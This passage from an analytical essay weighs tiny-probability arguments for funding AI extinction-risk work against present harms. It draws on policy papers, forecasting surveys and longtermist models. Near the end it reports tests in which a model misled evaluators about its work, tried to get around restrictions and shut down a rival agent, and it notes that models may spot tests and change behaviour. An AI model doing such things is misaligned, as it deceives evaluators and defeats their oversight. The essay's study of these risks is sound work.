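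Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They also claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that uncertainty applies to this claim too, so they can't be confident of it either. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on those who want to limit freedom. But a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and those people could equally demand reasons they can accept.

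The principle applies less strongly when a government is only spending money. Funding research on extinction restricts people no more than funding malaria medicine does. The ministry therefore has a stronger reason to demand public evidence before it bans an AI model than before it funds a study.

### Rights and large numbers

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the organisation AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the calculation itself. It argues that multiplying a guess by an almost unlimited number of future people gives false precision, because this treats experts' opinions like the measured frequencies of coin flips. The calculation also looks neutral, because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, but it leaves out values that are hard to quantify, such as dignity and justice. The paper favours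 a rights-based view, in which benefits to other people cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

This is a strong reason not to violate rights to try to prevent extinction. It is less useful for choosing between the ministry's two grants, since neither violates anyone's rights. On this view, the malaria programme would have priority only if children had a right to the medicine and future people had no comparable claim.

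Loi and colleagues also suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, prevent countries from coordinating and leave humanity unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this chain of events about as plausible as extinction by AI. But anyone who defends rights this way treats them as a means to survival, and must again compare small effects on the probability of extinction.

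If the two camps differ mainly over values, better evidence won't bring them together. In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break each guest's argument into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, which gave 7,526 contradictory pairs, and looked for the premises that led to each contradiction.

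Beliefs about causes made up 40.1% of these root disagreements, forecasts 25.7%, and values only 11.1%. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

The study compares podcast guests who think the danger is overstated with guests who think it is real, and podcast guests are not a sample of the public. It would count two guests as pessimists if both thought the danger was real, even if they disagreed about what governments owe to present victims. The study is therefore weak evidence about AlgorithmWatch's dispute with longtermists, but it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that much of the disagreement is about predictions that nobody can check yet.

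Koçak and colleagues also studied arguments about AI and jobs, where 47.8% of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Job losses usually count as a near-term risk, but near-term risks aren't always documented. A ministry that acted only on measured harm would have to set aside predictions of mass unemployment as well as predictions of extinction.

### Whether speculative risks draw attention from present harms

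Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harms already happening. Loi and colleagues make this claim about both attention and money. They point to $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and to a fellow it placed with a senator who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show that people worried about extinction have influence, but not that the money or the senator's time would otherwise have gone to present harms.

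Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, split the complaint into two steps. Talk of extinction would first have to cause some effect, such as more investment in AI or laws aimed mainly at future systems, and this effect would then have to draw attention away from present harms. They find little support for either step. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risks. They accept that some trade-offs are possible. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. The paper's examples show that politicians did not ignore present harms, but not whether they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

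Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made that comparison, at least for people's opinions, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

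Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effects of reading about existential risks.

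| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
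| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. The only sign of distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The third experiment did not reproduce it, and its estimate makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

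These results concern people's attitudes after reading a few headlines. A participant can rate both kinds of harm as very serious, but money that a ministry spends on one is no longer available for the other. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure budgets, officials' time or the content of laws, and years of news coverage could have effects that five headlines don't. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open whether institutions shift their funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

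Warnings about extinction may not be very effective at getting the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health. If talk of extinction does distract from documented harms, it probably distracts donors, officials and experts. To find out, researchers would have to track how these groups spend their money and time.

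### When the evidence may come too late

A government that acts only on documented harm would never act to prevent extinction, because no one would survive to document it. Governments face a milder version of this problem with any fast-changing technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it the *evidence dilemma*. AI changes quickly, while evidence about new risks and remedies is often slow to emerge. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful policies, but waiting may leave society vulnerable.

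How long to wait depends partly on whether a disaster gives warning. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and would prevent a disaster that otherwise has a 1% chance of happening (the numbers are invented). The government can impose the rule now, or wait and impose it only if clear warning signs appear. If L is the loss from the disaster and q is the chance that an approaching disaster gives warning in time, the expected cost of waiting is

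0.01 × (q × $10 billion + (1 − q) × L)

| Chance of a timely warning | Acting now is cheaper if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1 trillion |
| 90% | about $9.9 trillion |
| 99% | about $99 trillion |

Waiting for evidence is usually sensible for harms that reliably show warning signs. But if the possible loss has no upper limit, acting now looks better at any q below 100%, and speculative stakes can again outrank everything else. Someone who wants to avoid this can refuse to count future generations, as the ministry did, or demand a public justification for the 1%.

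In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) defends early concern as ordinary risk management. The worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. In 1986, engineers warned that cold weather made launching the space shuttle *Challenger* too dangerous. Managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. For AI that might threaten humanity, Price suggests that the acceptable risk is at most that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million.

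Price considers the worry that this reasoning would forbid almost anything if somebody described a large enough disaster, as in Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, and that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. This reply is more convincing for the shuttle than for AI. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the system and had data on its seals, whereas nobody has yet studied an AI system that could overpower humanity. Price thinks this difference is one of degree, and that decision-makers must use whatever rough estimates they have.

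Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions. Both sides are considering how much harm a mistake would do. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is terrible, while criminal courts demand strong proof because convicting an innocent person is terrible. The two positions are compatible if governments need little evidence to investigate a danger and much more to restrict people because of it.

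### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. They also called for more research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technologies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that governments that demand too much evidence before acting may never get it.

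AI companies control much of the evidence of harm. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can usually train a language model to stop making openly prejudiced statements, but subtler biases remain. A good safety record can also end suddenly, as the space shuttle *Challenger*'s did after nine successful flights.

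A demand for measurement can therefore delay action on present harms too. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a Stanford adviser, who dismissed action on AI discrimination because there was no "massive evidence" of a problem. People who want governments to put present victims first have reason to be careful about demanding measurement, since opponents can use the same demand against those victims.

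Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the campaigns that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used to delay regulation. They add that five of the 2024 proposal's 17 authors had ties to industry that they did not disclose in it. This is a good reason to examine the proposal closely, but it doesn't show that it is wrong.

Their solution distinguishes two kinds of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do with their systems, and weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. *Process regulation* governs how developers work, for example by making them register powerful models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt these rules sooner, since they produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted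 nine and the United States one.

Companies might object to the paperwork, or fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to take the most burdensome steps, and that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. Bommasani and colleagues had also called for a registry and incident reports, but without saying what regulators should do. By mid-2025, advocates of evidence-based policy were asking governments to require more disclosure and to protect outside researchers, so the two sides had come to agree on much of what to do first.

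Process rules also meet most of Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions, because they restrict little and would be useful even if AI posed no risk of extinction. They raise the chance of a timely warning (q in the example above) but can't guarantee one, because a disaster could happen without any smaller incident to report beforehand.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan recommended resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In their 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that rules need stronger justification if they respond to harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restrict people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypass normal democratic procedures. The more of these features a rule has,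 the stronger its justification must be.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting dangerous AI capabilities delays their spread by a few months at most, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. They would rather screen orders for synthetic biology materials that someone could use to make a weapon, and help hospitals and power grid operators find flaws in their software. These measures make sense whether or not a threat comes from AI. But screening also burdens customers who have done nothing wrong, so it differs only in degree from the rules Kapoor and Narayanan oppose. Resilience can prevent some disasters and help society recover from others, but recovery is impossible after extinction.

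Between these positions, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that governments act on the best available evidence, state their uncertainties, and revise the rules as they learn more, rather than wait for definitive proof or impose broad restrictions on speculative claims alone. This approach is sensible when a bad rule produces visible results, but if a rule meant to prevent extinction is too weak, the first clear sign might be the disaster itself.

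Officials often lack evidence about AI they already use. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reports that governments are making decisions about AI in welfare benefits, child welfare and public safety before they can measure its effects on the public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that no single body can form an expert consensus. A ministry that ranked harms by the quality of the evidence would put malaria above the harms from some of these programmes, as well as above extinction. But a family that wrongly loses its benefits can appeal, and with funding, researchers can count such cases within a few years.

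## How small the probabilities are in real cases

The practical importance of the dispute over tiny probabilities depends on how small the probabilities in real proposals are. Critics sometimes dismiss work on AI safety as a Pascal's mugging. A common reply is that many experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at several percent. This reply confuses the chance of a catastrophe with the chance that a donor's money will change the outcome. The donor needs to know the second, which can be tiny even when a catastrophe is as likely as not.

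Suppose astronomers announce that a large asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger offers to push it aside with his mind for $5. The danger is real, but the offer is still a mugging, because paying him almost certainly changes nothing. A space agency that wants the same $5 for a rocket has a much better claim. So a high risk of disaster alone doesn't show that AI safety work is worth funding. Critics who call the work a mugging also need to show that the people doing it have almost no chance of making a difference.

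Some people who worry about AI say their chance of influencing what happens is far from tiny. They argue that a few company heads and politicians will make the main decisions, and that almost anyone can reach one of them through about four introductions. This describes a route to influence but doesn't give the probability that it works. If each person in the chain has a 1 in 100 chance of persuading the next, the chance that all four steps succeed is 1 in 100 million.

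### When help might do harm

An attempt to prevent a disaster can also cause one. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney therefore measures an action's effect as a difference between two probabilities, which can be negative. If the foundation's grant has a three in 100 million chance of preventing extinction and a two in 100 million chance of causing it, the net effect is one in 100 million. With a trillion future people at stake, the grant saves 10,000 lives in expectation. If the staff have mistaken each probability for the other, it loses 10,000 lives in expectation.

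Thorstad notes that Ord and others who worry about extinction oppose research on deflecting asteroids. The same technology could steer an asteroid towards the Earth, and they think its military and mining uses make that a greater danger than a natural impact.

People also disagree about whether AI companies' safety efforts raise or lower the risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei argues that a company has to build leading models to raise safety standards across the industry. Calvin's complaints include deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. A donor who funds safety research at such a company may make the technology safer, make it arrive sooner, or both.

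Cluelessness is the inability to say whether an action makes the far future better or worse. In the easy version, the possible harms and benefits look exactly alike, so they cancel, leaving only the foreseeable effects to consider. In the harder version, there are specific reasons to expect both harm and benefit, and no way to weigh them.

Suppose the foundation's staff can say only that the net effect of the extinction project lies between −1 and +3 in 100 million. With a trillion future people, the project is worth anything from −10,000 to +30,000 lives. The malaria programme's 250 lives fall inside that range, so the staff can't say which grant is better. Assuming a larger future population doesn't help, because it widens the range in both directions.

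Cluelessness doesn't put the malaria programme ahead either. Saving children changes the size of later generations, the growth of economies and the results of elections, and nobody can follow those effects for a thousand years. To prefer the malaria programme, the staff need a further principle that lets them set aside effects they cannot assess. The philosopher G. E. Moore came close to stating one in 1903, when he wrote that people generally think they have acted rationally if they secure a balance of good within a few years, months or days. Tarsney avoids the problem by assuming in his models that every probability is a single number.

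### From one in a million to one in 50 trillion

People often act on very small probabilities, and few people think they are victims of Pascal's mugging when they do. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, yet pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, and one pilot's preparation on one flight lowers that risk only slightly. In an election with ten million voters, a single vote has perhaps a one in a million chance of deciding the result if the race is close, and about one in ten million if it is less close.

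These examples show that a one-in-a-million chance isn't too small to act on. They also have better evidence behind them than most arguments about extinction. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year and can count engine failures and crashes. Estimates for voting use a model of elections that researchers can check against past results.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of careful spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction within a century at 0.1% or more, and multiply this by the share of such catastrophes they think the spending would prevent, which is at least 1%. Surveys of AI researchers give some support to the first number, since typical answers were higher. The second is the philosophers' own estimate. If every dollar is equally effective, $1 million lowers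 the risk by one in 100 million, the same as the invented figure for the foundation's second applicant.

Tarsney also calculates a much lower figure for $1 million, meant as a lower bound. He considers it safe to assume that if all of humanity worked only on survival for the next thousand years, the chance of surviving those years would rise by at least one percentage point. Five billion workers would put in about 10^16 hours, and $1 million buys about 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total. Two trillionths of one percentage point is 2 × 10^-14, or one in 50 trillion.

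This estimate is almost certainly too low, because the first efforts to solve a neglected problem usually achieve more than later ones, and work done now can prevent disasters that work done in 500 years would come too late to stop. For comparison, Tarsney cites two estimates from 2017. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would remove at least 1% of the risk that misused biotechnology causes extinction this century. They put that risk between 1.6 in a million and 2%. Benjamin Todd suggested that $100 billion could lower the total risk of extinction by one percentage point.

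| Estimate | Fall in risk per $1 million | People at stake needed to equal 250 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's floor | 2 × 10^-14 | 12.5 quadrillion |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, low risk | 6.4 × 10^-14 | about 4 quadrillion |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, high risk | 8 × 10^-10 | about 310 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound | 1 × 10^-8 | 25 billion |
| Todd | 1 × 10^-7 | 2.5 billion |

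The highest estimate is five million times the lowest. The extinction project does better than the malaria programme on Todd's figure, even if the staff count only people alive now. If they use Tarsney's lower bound, a trillion future people add only 0.02 of a life. Nobody has measured any of these effects, and three of the five estimates are deliberately cautious.

The answer also depends on who is choosing. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, spending the whole $1 billion is more likely to make a difference than a precaution with a one-in-a-million chance of mattering. A single person's forty-year career, which costs about $4 million at Tarsney's wage, has a four-in-100-million chance of making a difference.

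### What one safer century is worth

So far, the number of future people has been an assumption. Thorstad uses a simple model from Ord to show how strongly that number depends on the risks that remain after this century.

Let v be the value of one century of human life, and let r be the chance that humanity dies out in any given century. Both stay the same forever, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

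v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

which is 4v if r is 20% and 999v if r is 0.1%.

Now suppose that an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, and these add up to v/r. The action is therefore worth

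fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk, but the survivors are also more likely to die out soon afterwards. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only v.

Comparing equal fractions may be unfair, since cutting a risk from 20% to 10% may be much harder than cutting one from 2% to 1%. If an action instead lowers the risk by a fixed amount, such as one in 100 million, its value is that amount multiplied by v/r, so the action is less valuable when the risk is high in every century. If each century contains ten billion lives, the foundation's extinction project saves 500 lives in expectation when the risk is 20% per century, 5,000 when it is 2%, and 100,000 when it is 0.1%.

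The first of those figures is only twice the malaria programme's 250. Someone who expects a 20% risk in every century therefore can't claim that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly better than every other cause, though it may still be somewhat better.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model. An action that removed a tenth of the risk in *every* future century would still be worth only 0.56v at a 20% risk. Assuming that value grows over time has a larger effect. If century n is n² times as valuable as the first, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5v at a 20% risk and about 50,000v at 0.2%. If value grows with n³ instead, it is worth 60.5v and about 75 million v. In each case, most of the enormous value depends on the risk being low.

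### When the danger is about to pass

Under the time of perils hypothesis, the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, s. In Thorstad's model, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, which never exceeds fv. The second is the added chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period and by the value of the safe future. With r at 20%, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth 0.1v without the hypothesis.

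| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

In the most favourable case, the value is 1,600 times that in the simple model, which raises the foundation's project from 500 expected lives to about 800,000. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, nearly all of this gain disappears, because humanity would then have only about a one in 70,000 chance of reaching safety.

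Thorstad illustrates the difference with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending a great deal to survive makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend. If it lasts a year, the chance of survival is about 4 in 10^36, and the person would do better to enjoy the time that remains.

The risk has to fall by a factor of 2,000 to get from 20% to 0.01%, and Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall. One is that humanity will become wiser, and Thorstad considers what would happen if countries acted together for everyone's benefit. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would multiply the population each of them cares about by at most twenty, which is a large improvement but far short of 2,000.

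The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's more precise argument is that people should spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In his model, the risk may rise for centuries, but under a range of conditions a society that spends its resources in the best way eventually drives it towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry people most come from new technology. Real countries also have a reason to spend too little, since each would like others to pay for the world's safety.

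Settling other planets is the third possibility. It would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes this century at about one in 10,000, and the total existential risk at one in six. A hostile AI or an engineered disease could probably follow people to Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but Thorstad expects them to take many thousands of years, by which time the gains in the table would have disappeared.

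Thorstad leaves out a fourth possibility, that advanced AI itself ends the dangerous period. This is a serious omission because many of the highest estimates of present risk concern AI. The possibility is also close to one of the two routes to safety that Chappell finds credible. Thorstad's objections therefore weaken the time of perils hypothesis but do not show that it deserves negligible credence. Even a 1% credence would give the foundation's project about 8,500 expected lives in the most favourable case in the table, which is why Thorstad also disputes how people arrive at such credences.

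### Where the case depends on minuscule chances

Tarsney asks a similar question with more detailed models. A philanthropist has $1 million and can spend it on public health, which saves about 333 lives at $3,000 each, or on reducing existential risk. The second option raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by p. Its benefit then lasts until an event cancels it. Humanity might die out later anyway, or, if it has already died out, another intelligent species might take its place. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), so

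expected value = p × ∫ (value per year at time t) × e^(−rt) dt

Tarsney sets p at the floor of 2 × 10^-14 and measures value in units equal to the public health grant.

In the *steady state model*, humanity stays in the solar system and produces the same value every year, about 600,000 units. Multiplying this by p gives 1.2 × 10^-8 units per year. The total expected value is roughly this divided by r, so the extinction option has the higher expected value only if r is below about 1.2 × 10^-8, or one cancelling event in 83 million years. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding for a civilisation confined to one star.

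In the *cubic growth model*, people start settling other stars in a thousand years, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars reached grows with t³, and each star supports 300 million people on average. The extinction option has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.000135 per year, or one event every 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks the true rate may well be lower, but that this is far from obvious.

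| Cancelling events per year | Value if humanity stays near the Sun | Value if humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | about 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | about 47 million |

Dividing r by ten multiplies the value by about 10,000 in part of the last column, because the integral of t³e^(−rt) is proportional to 1/r⁴. Small disagreements about how stable a distant civilisation would be can therefore change the result greatly.

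For a philanthropist who doesn't know which model is right, Tarsney suggests giving the cubic growth model at least a one in 1,000 chance and, within that model, giving at least a one in 1,000 chance to a rate of one event per million years or lower. Multiplied together, these give a probability of at least one in a million. One millionth of 47 million is 47, so on these guesses the extinction option is worth at least 47 times as much as the public health grant.

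But almost all of that value comes from cases in which both guesses are right and the $1 million makes the difference. The chance of this is 10^-6 × 2 × 10^-14, or 2 × 10^-20, which is far below even Monton's threshold. Tarsney also considers a one-in-a-million chance that people surround stars with computers running simulated minds, enough for the equivalent of 10^25 happy lives per star. That possibility raises the expected value much further and makes it depend on even smaller probabilities. One reviewer of the paper thought the chance of such simulations might be as low as 10^-1000, an estimate Tarsney considers overconfident.

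Someone with different estimates can reach the same conclusion without relying on such small probabilities. If $1 million lowers the risk by one in 10 million, as Todd's figure implies, and the favourable assumptions about space are each more likely than not, the relevant probability is about one in 100 million or higher. Tarsney finds both views reasonable and concludes that the case for longtermism may depend either on disputable factual claims or on a willingness to act on minuscule probabilities.

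The estimate of p may be the most important of these facts. If Greaves and MacAskill's one in 100 million replaces Tarsney's floor, the extinction option has the higher expected value in the steady state model as long as r is below 0.6% per year, or about 45% per century. This holds even without space settlement. A donor therefore needs the more speculative claims about space settlement, and a willingness to act on very small probabilities, only if they accept Tarsney's floor but not the higher figure.

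### What forecasters expect from AI

Evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe consists mostly of forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, and paid them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute, reports a median of 2.13% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts. For extinction by AI, Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives 0.4% and 3%, respectively.

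Months of discussion didn't bring the experts and superforecasters into agreement. About 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the choice of experts may have raised their median estimate. Paying forecasters for accuracy is also of little use, because nobody would be alive to be paid for correctly predicting extinction.

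The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 other questions with answers known by mid-2025, so their record doesn't settle which group to trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute also arranged a discussion in 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. This gap is much larger, but the organisers had chosen the participants because they disagreed strongly.

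The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey, from May and June 2026, on how the danger depends on the speed of progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Rapid progress means that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. The median expert also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters are therefore not less worried than experts about harm from AI on this smaller scale.

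All of these medians are far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Even the sceptics' 0.12% is more than one in 1,000, though the medians are still only opinions. The larger figures also can't be used as estimates of the chance of extinction, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive.

### Whether AI systems would seek power

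An important argument behind forecasts of existential catastrophe is that AI systems might try to take power from people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version. Its first premises are that by 2070, powerful AI agents will be feasible, people will have strong incentives to build them, and agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents that merely look attractive to use. The remaining premises are that some agents will then seek power over people, that they will succeed in disempowering humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

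The usual argument for the power-seeking step is that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that it often does, but points out that this is far from enough. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about things such as fairness and other people's welfare. For the argument to work, an AI agent would have to want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

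An AI system can be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what people want, without posing much danger. One example would be a system that valued people drinking green tea a little too highly. Researchers have found many real cases of misaligned behaviour, such as an agent that learned to open chests with keys but began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad argues that these cases come nowhere near the ambition to rule humanity, and that many involve very simple systems. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

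That answer shows the model could recognise a bad plan when someone described it, but it is weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do during a long task when nobody has pointed out the moral problem. Newer models have also misbehaved in more worrying ways. The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around restrictions. In one experiment, where several AI agents competed for resources, it shut down a rival. These tests show that such behaviour isn't confined to simple systems, but the situations were artificial and designed to provoke bad behaviour, and shutting down a rival program is far less extreme than seeking control of humanity.

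Thorstad's criticism lowers the probability of one important step, but it would have to lower that probability enormously to make the risk Pascalian. Suppose someone gives each of Carlsmith's six claims a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance of catastrophe is then about 1.6%. If Thorstad persuades that person to lower the claim about seeking power to 1%, the total falls to about 0.03%, or one in 3,200. A government would still take a one in 3,200 chance of losing control of the world very seriously.

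### Evidence that safety work reduces the risk

Anthropic publishes reports on the risk from its own models and the measures against it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers misaligned behaviour, AI systems that automate research, and chemical and biological weapons. In that report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

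METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but it was far from satisfied with Anthropic's argument and wasn't confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training.

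This conclusion is compatible with the experts' 10%, because METR was judging existing models and the experts were looking ahead to 2100. If models' limited ability keeps the risk low, that protection will weaken as they improve. Better safeguards would then matter more, but that doesn't show that another $1 million from the foundation would produce them.

It is hard to test whether a safeguard works. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more often than researchers realise and change their behaviour. If a company trains a model to behave better and it then misbehaves less often in tests, the model might only have become better at spotting tests.

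Craters and telescopes provide evidence about the danger from asteroids. In 2022 NASA also crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measured the change in its orbit, which is evidence that at least one method of deflection can work, even if researching it carries risks of its own. For a takeover by AI, there are many forecasts of the danger but no comparable test of a remedy.

The calculation behind Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound shows how much this gap matters. The chance that $1 billion prevents extinction is the chance of extinction from AI multiplied by the share of those cases that the money would prevent. The table applies this to the 2022 forecasts and divides by 1,000 to find the effect of $1 million. It counts only the eight billion people alive now and treats all of them as still at risk when the catastrophe comes.

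| Share of cases that $1 billion prevents | Expected lives saved per $1 million, if the risk is 0.4% | Expected lives saved per $1 million, if the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 320 | 2,400 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 240 |
| 0.01% | 3.2 | 24 |

Replacing the superforecasters' estimate with the experts' multiplies the result by 7.5. Moving from the bottom row to the top multiplies it by 100, and the staff can't determine which row is right from forecasts of the danger. If $1 billion prevents 1% of cases, the extinction project saves more lives in expectation than the malaria programme's 250 on either group's forecast, even without counting future people. If the share is 0.1% or less, the project comes out ahead on either forecast only if the staff count future generations.

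## How economists dealt with an unbounded expected loss from climate change

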